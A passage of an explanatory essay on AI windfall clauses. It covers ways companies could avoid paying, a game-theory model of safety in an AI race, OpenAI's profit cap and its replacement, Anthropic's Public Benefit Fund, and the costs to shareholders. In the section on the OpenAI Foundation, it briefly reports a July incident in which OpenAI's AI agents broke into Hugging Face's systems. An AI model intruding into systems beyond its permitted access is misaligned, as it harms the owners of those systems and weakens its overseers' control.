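- **Moving profits to another company in the same group.** The clause can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits.
- **Paying the profits to shareholders first.** The law generally forbids this, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays a dividend.
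- **Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed.** The sale price would count as profit, so the clause would still apply to it. But the company could sell or license the technology early, before anyone knew what it was worth.
- **Spending the profits.** A developer that puts all its revenue into research and computing power may report almost no profit, however valuable it becomes.

Spending is probably the hardest to prevent, because a growing AI company would do it anyway. A clause based on market value would avoid this problem, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no money.

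*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's essay on English law, adds that breaking the contract could be cheaper than keeping it. If the company sold its technology before the windfall, the charity would have to prove how much it had lost. A judge who thought the windfall was "remote speculation" would award nothing for it. Suppose the company expects to owe $230 billion if it keeps the contract, and thinks there is a 30% chance it would be made to pay that amount if it broke it. With $1 billion in legal costs, breaking the contract would cost it $70 billion on average.

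The essay suggests promising shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Shares would also gain value even if the company reported no profit. But a contract is little use if the company becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the charity access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit.

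### Who would distribute the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a fund run by experts, a trust that belongs equally to everyone alive, and a group of teams that would apply AI to problems such as disease. A fund run by experts could probably do more good per dollar than equal payments. The charity evaluator GiveWell rates malaria prevention and deworming as more cost-effective than giving people cash. But equal payments leave less room for favouritism. If the $230 billion from a company earning 2% of world product were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would get about $28, which would hardly matter to most Americans. The same money would provide $230 each if it went only to the world's poorest billion people.

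The idea of a trust for everyone led to an organisation called the Windfall Trust. The Future of Life Institute says the organisation originally aimed to create a fund in which every person on Earth would have a share. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* now calls it a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. Its current work includes plans for individual countries, according to the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

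The global fund remains a proposal. In her essay *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the organisation's founding researchers, argues for regular payments to individuals, starting in the poorest communities and expanding as money came in. She thinks the original clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She would also consider public shareholdings, taxes, and a charge on large companies that replace many workers with AI. These sources could raise much more than voluntary promises, but most would need the international agreement that a windfall clause was meant to make unnecessary.

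### Whether a clause would make an AI race safer

Promising to share a windfall might also lead AI companies to take fewer safety risks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to an earlier model of a race between AI developers. Each developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every developer gets nothing.

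Developers cut safety because they dislike losing. The model calls this enmity, e, which is 0 if a rival's victory is as good as their own and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If the most capable developer is ahead by Δ, then

winner's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. The developers' dislike of the causes that receive the money, d, runs from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause reduces enmity to

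e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

If the winner gives away half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. Safety rises to 0.72, so the chance of disaster falls to 28%. The winner's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65 of the full prize, because the winner is much more likely to survive.

The clause helps most when the race is most dangerous. In the model's standard case of two developers and an enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster without a clause is 23%, and the formula gives 45% for five developers. Two developers would gain on average from pledging the entire prize if d were below about 0.4, and five would gain if d were below about 0.67.

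The clause has no effect on safety if developers think the donations are as bad as a disaster. If the leader is so far ahead that it can maintain full safety anyway, the clause only costs it money. The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Getting them all to sign could cause legal trouble, because the British competition regulator might treat a heavily publicised, industry-wide clause as unlawful coordination. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, by the same law student, describes this as unlikely but worth guarding against.

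Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, the leading developer would often want to leave the clause once it learned it was ahead, although they conclude that no developer would have an incentive to do so. In the standard case with d at 0.4, a leader that has pledged everything can expect 0.6 of the full prize. It would do better without the clause whenever its lead was above 0.3, which happens about 72% of the time. The leader might still accept a weaker clause.

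The pledge also has to be large to change behaviour much. The illustrative schedule takes about 10% from a company earning 2% of world product. With τ at 0.1 in the earlier example, the chance of disaster would fall only from 60% to 56%.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it changed from a nonprofit into a company that a nonprofit controlled. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive any returns above investors' caps. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in return.

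Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups, values this stake at close to $200 billion, a little under a quarter of OpenAI's March valuation. The cap and the stake would pay the nonprofit very differently. To simplify, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all with a 100-fold cap, and the nonprofit now owns exactly a quarter of the company.

| Total the company ever pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
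|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $125 billion |
| $1.33 trillion | $330 billion | $330 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The public gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for a large sum in more ordinary outcomes. The Foundation can also spend money now, without waiting for investors to reach a cap. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5% of its stake, whereas American law would require a private foundation with the same stake to spend about 5%, or $10 billion.

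The Foundation is also supposed to control the company. It appoints the directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. These terms were among 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before they let the restructuring go ahead.

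In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain complained that the Foundation seemed to have no staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI and still had no chief executive. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The campaign judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put its mission first on safety, citing the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found OpenAI compliant on other terms and noted that the safety committee had twice formally requested model delays. The campaign opposed the restructuring from the start, and much of the relevant evidence isn't public, so its findings are best treated as unsettled.

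The effect of the proposed 5% gift of shares to the American government would depend on whose shares OpenAI used. If they came from the OpenAI Foundation, the gift would move money from a charity with a worldwide mission to one country's government, and other shareholders would give up nothing.

### Anthropic's fund and personal pledges

Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, shortly before it went public. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rose by 50% above a baseline. If each step is half the baseline value, the board could add 8% if the company's value tripled from the baseline.

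At the offering valuation, 5% is worth $75 billion, or about $9 for each person in the world. The fund doesn't depend on profit, so it avoids the main weakness of the windfall clause. But the board can decide not to make the later contributions, and only those resemble a windfall clause.

Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches some of its employees' donations of shares. Diamandis estimates that the fund, the pledges and the matching together direct about 20% of the company towards the public good. The founders own 12.6% of the company, so their pledges account for about half of that 20%. Personal pledges cost other shareholders nothing, but founders can take decades to fulfil them and can choose which causes receive the money. Pledges are also usually much harder to enforce than a contract with a charity.

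### One winner or many

A windfall clause raises a lot of money only if one or two companies earn most of the profit. Suppose AI companies together earn profits of $4.4 trillion, or 4% of world product, split equally among them. The table compares the illustrative schedule with a 25% tax on profits, assuming that no company avoids either.

| Companies sharing the profit | Profit of each | Total paid under the clause | Total paid in tax |
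|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.4 trillion | $670 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2 | $2.2 trillion | $460 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 4 | $1.1 trillion | $40 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 40 | $110 billion | Nothing | $1.1 trillion |

Taxation and broad ownership collect the same amount in all four cases, while the windfall clause depends on the emergence of an extreme form of the superstar firm. The clause would fail if rivals eroded the leader's profits, as they usually have, or if most of the money went to chipmakers that hadn't signed.

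A windfall clause could leave the public worse off if it helped companies resist taxes, because governments would give up reliable revenue for a payment that might never come. O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as an addition to taxation, but they also tell companies that signing could make heavy taxes less likely.

### What shareholders lose, and what changes at a listing

The clause would take the most from shareholders in the outcome that may account for much of their shares' value. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning $100 billion a year and a 10% chance of earning $5.5 trillion, or 5% of world product. Its expected profit is $640 billion a year, of which $550 billion comes from the unlikely outcome. The company would probably never owe anything under the clause, but if it earned the $5.5 trillion, it would owe $890 billion a year. The expected payment is $89 billion a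 year, or about 14% of expected profit, so the shares might be worth about 14% less. People who hold AI shares as insurance against losing their wages would also get a smaller payout when they needed it.

Before a company goes public, its founders and a few large investors can agree to promise the public a share of any windfall. If they announce the promise before the offering, new investors can pay less for their shares to allow for it, and the earlier owners bear the cost. Google did something similar in 2004, when it announced at its IPO that it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to charity.

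If a company is already listed when it promises to share a windfall, it takes money from shareholders who bought at a price that didn't account for the promise. It would have to persuade thousands of shareholders, including funds with a duty to earn money for their savers, and any of them could sue. But a listed company has to publish audited accounts, so a charity could check its profits without taking the company's word for them.

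OpenAI will face these questions if it lists in 2027. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm beforehand that the Foundation will keep its power to appoint directors and that the safety committee will keep its contractual rights. The Foundation has some leverage, because OpenAI needs its written approval to create any new class of shares that can vote for directors.
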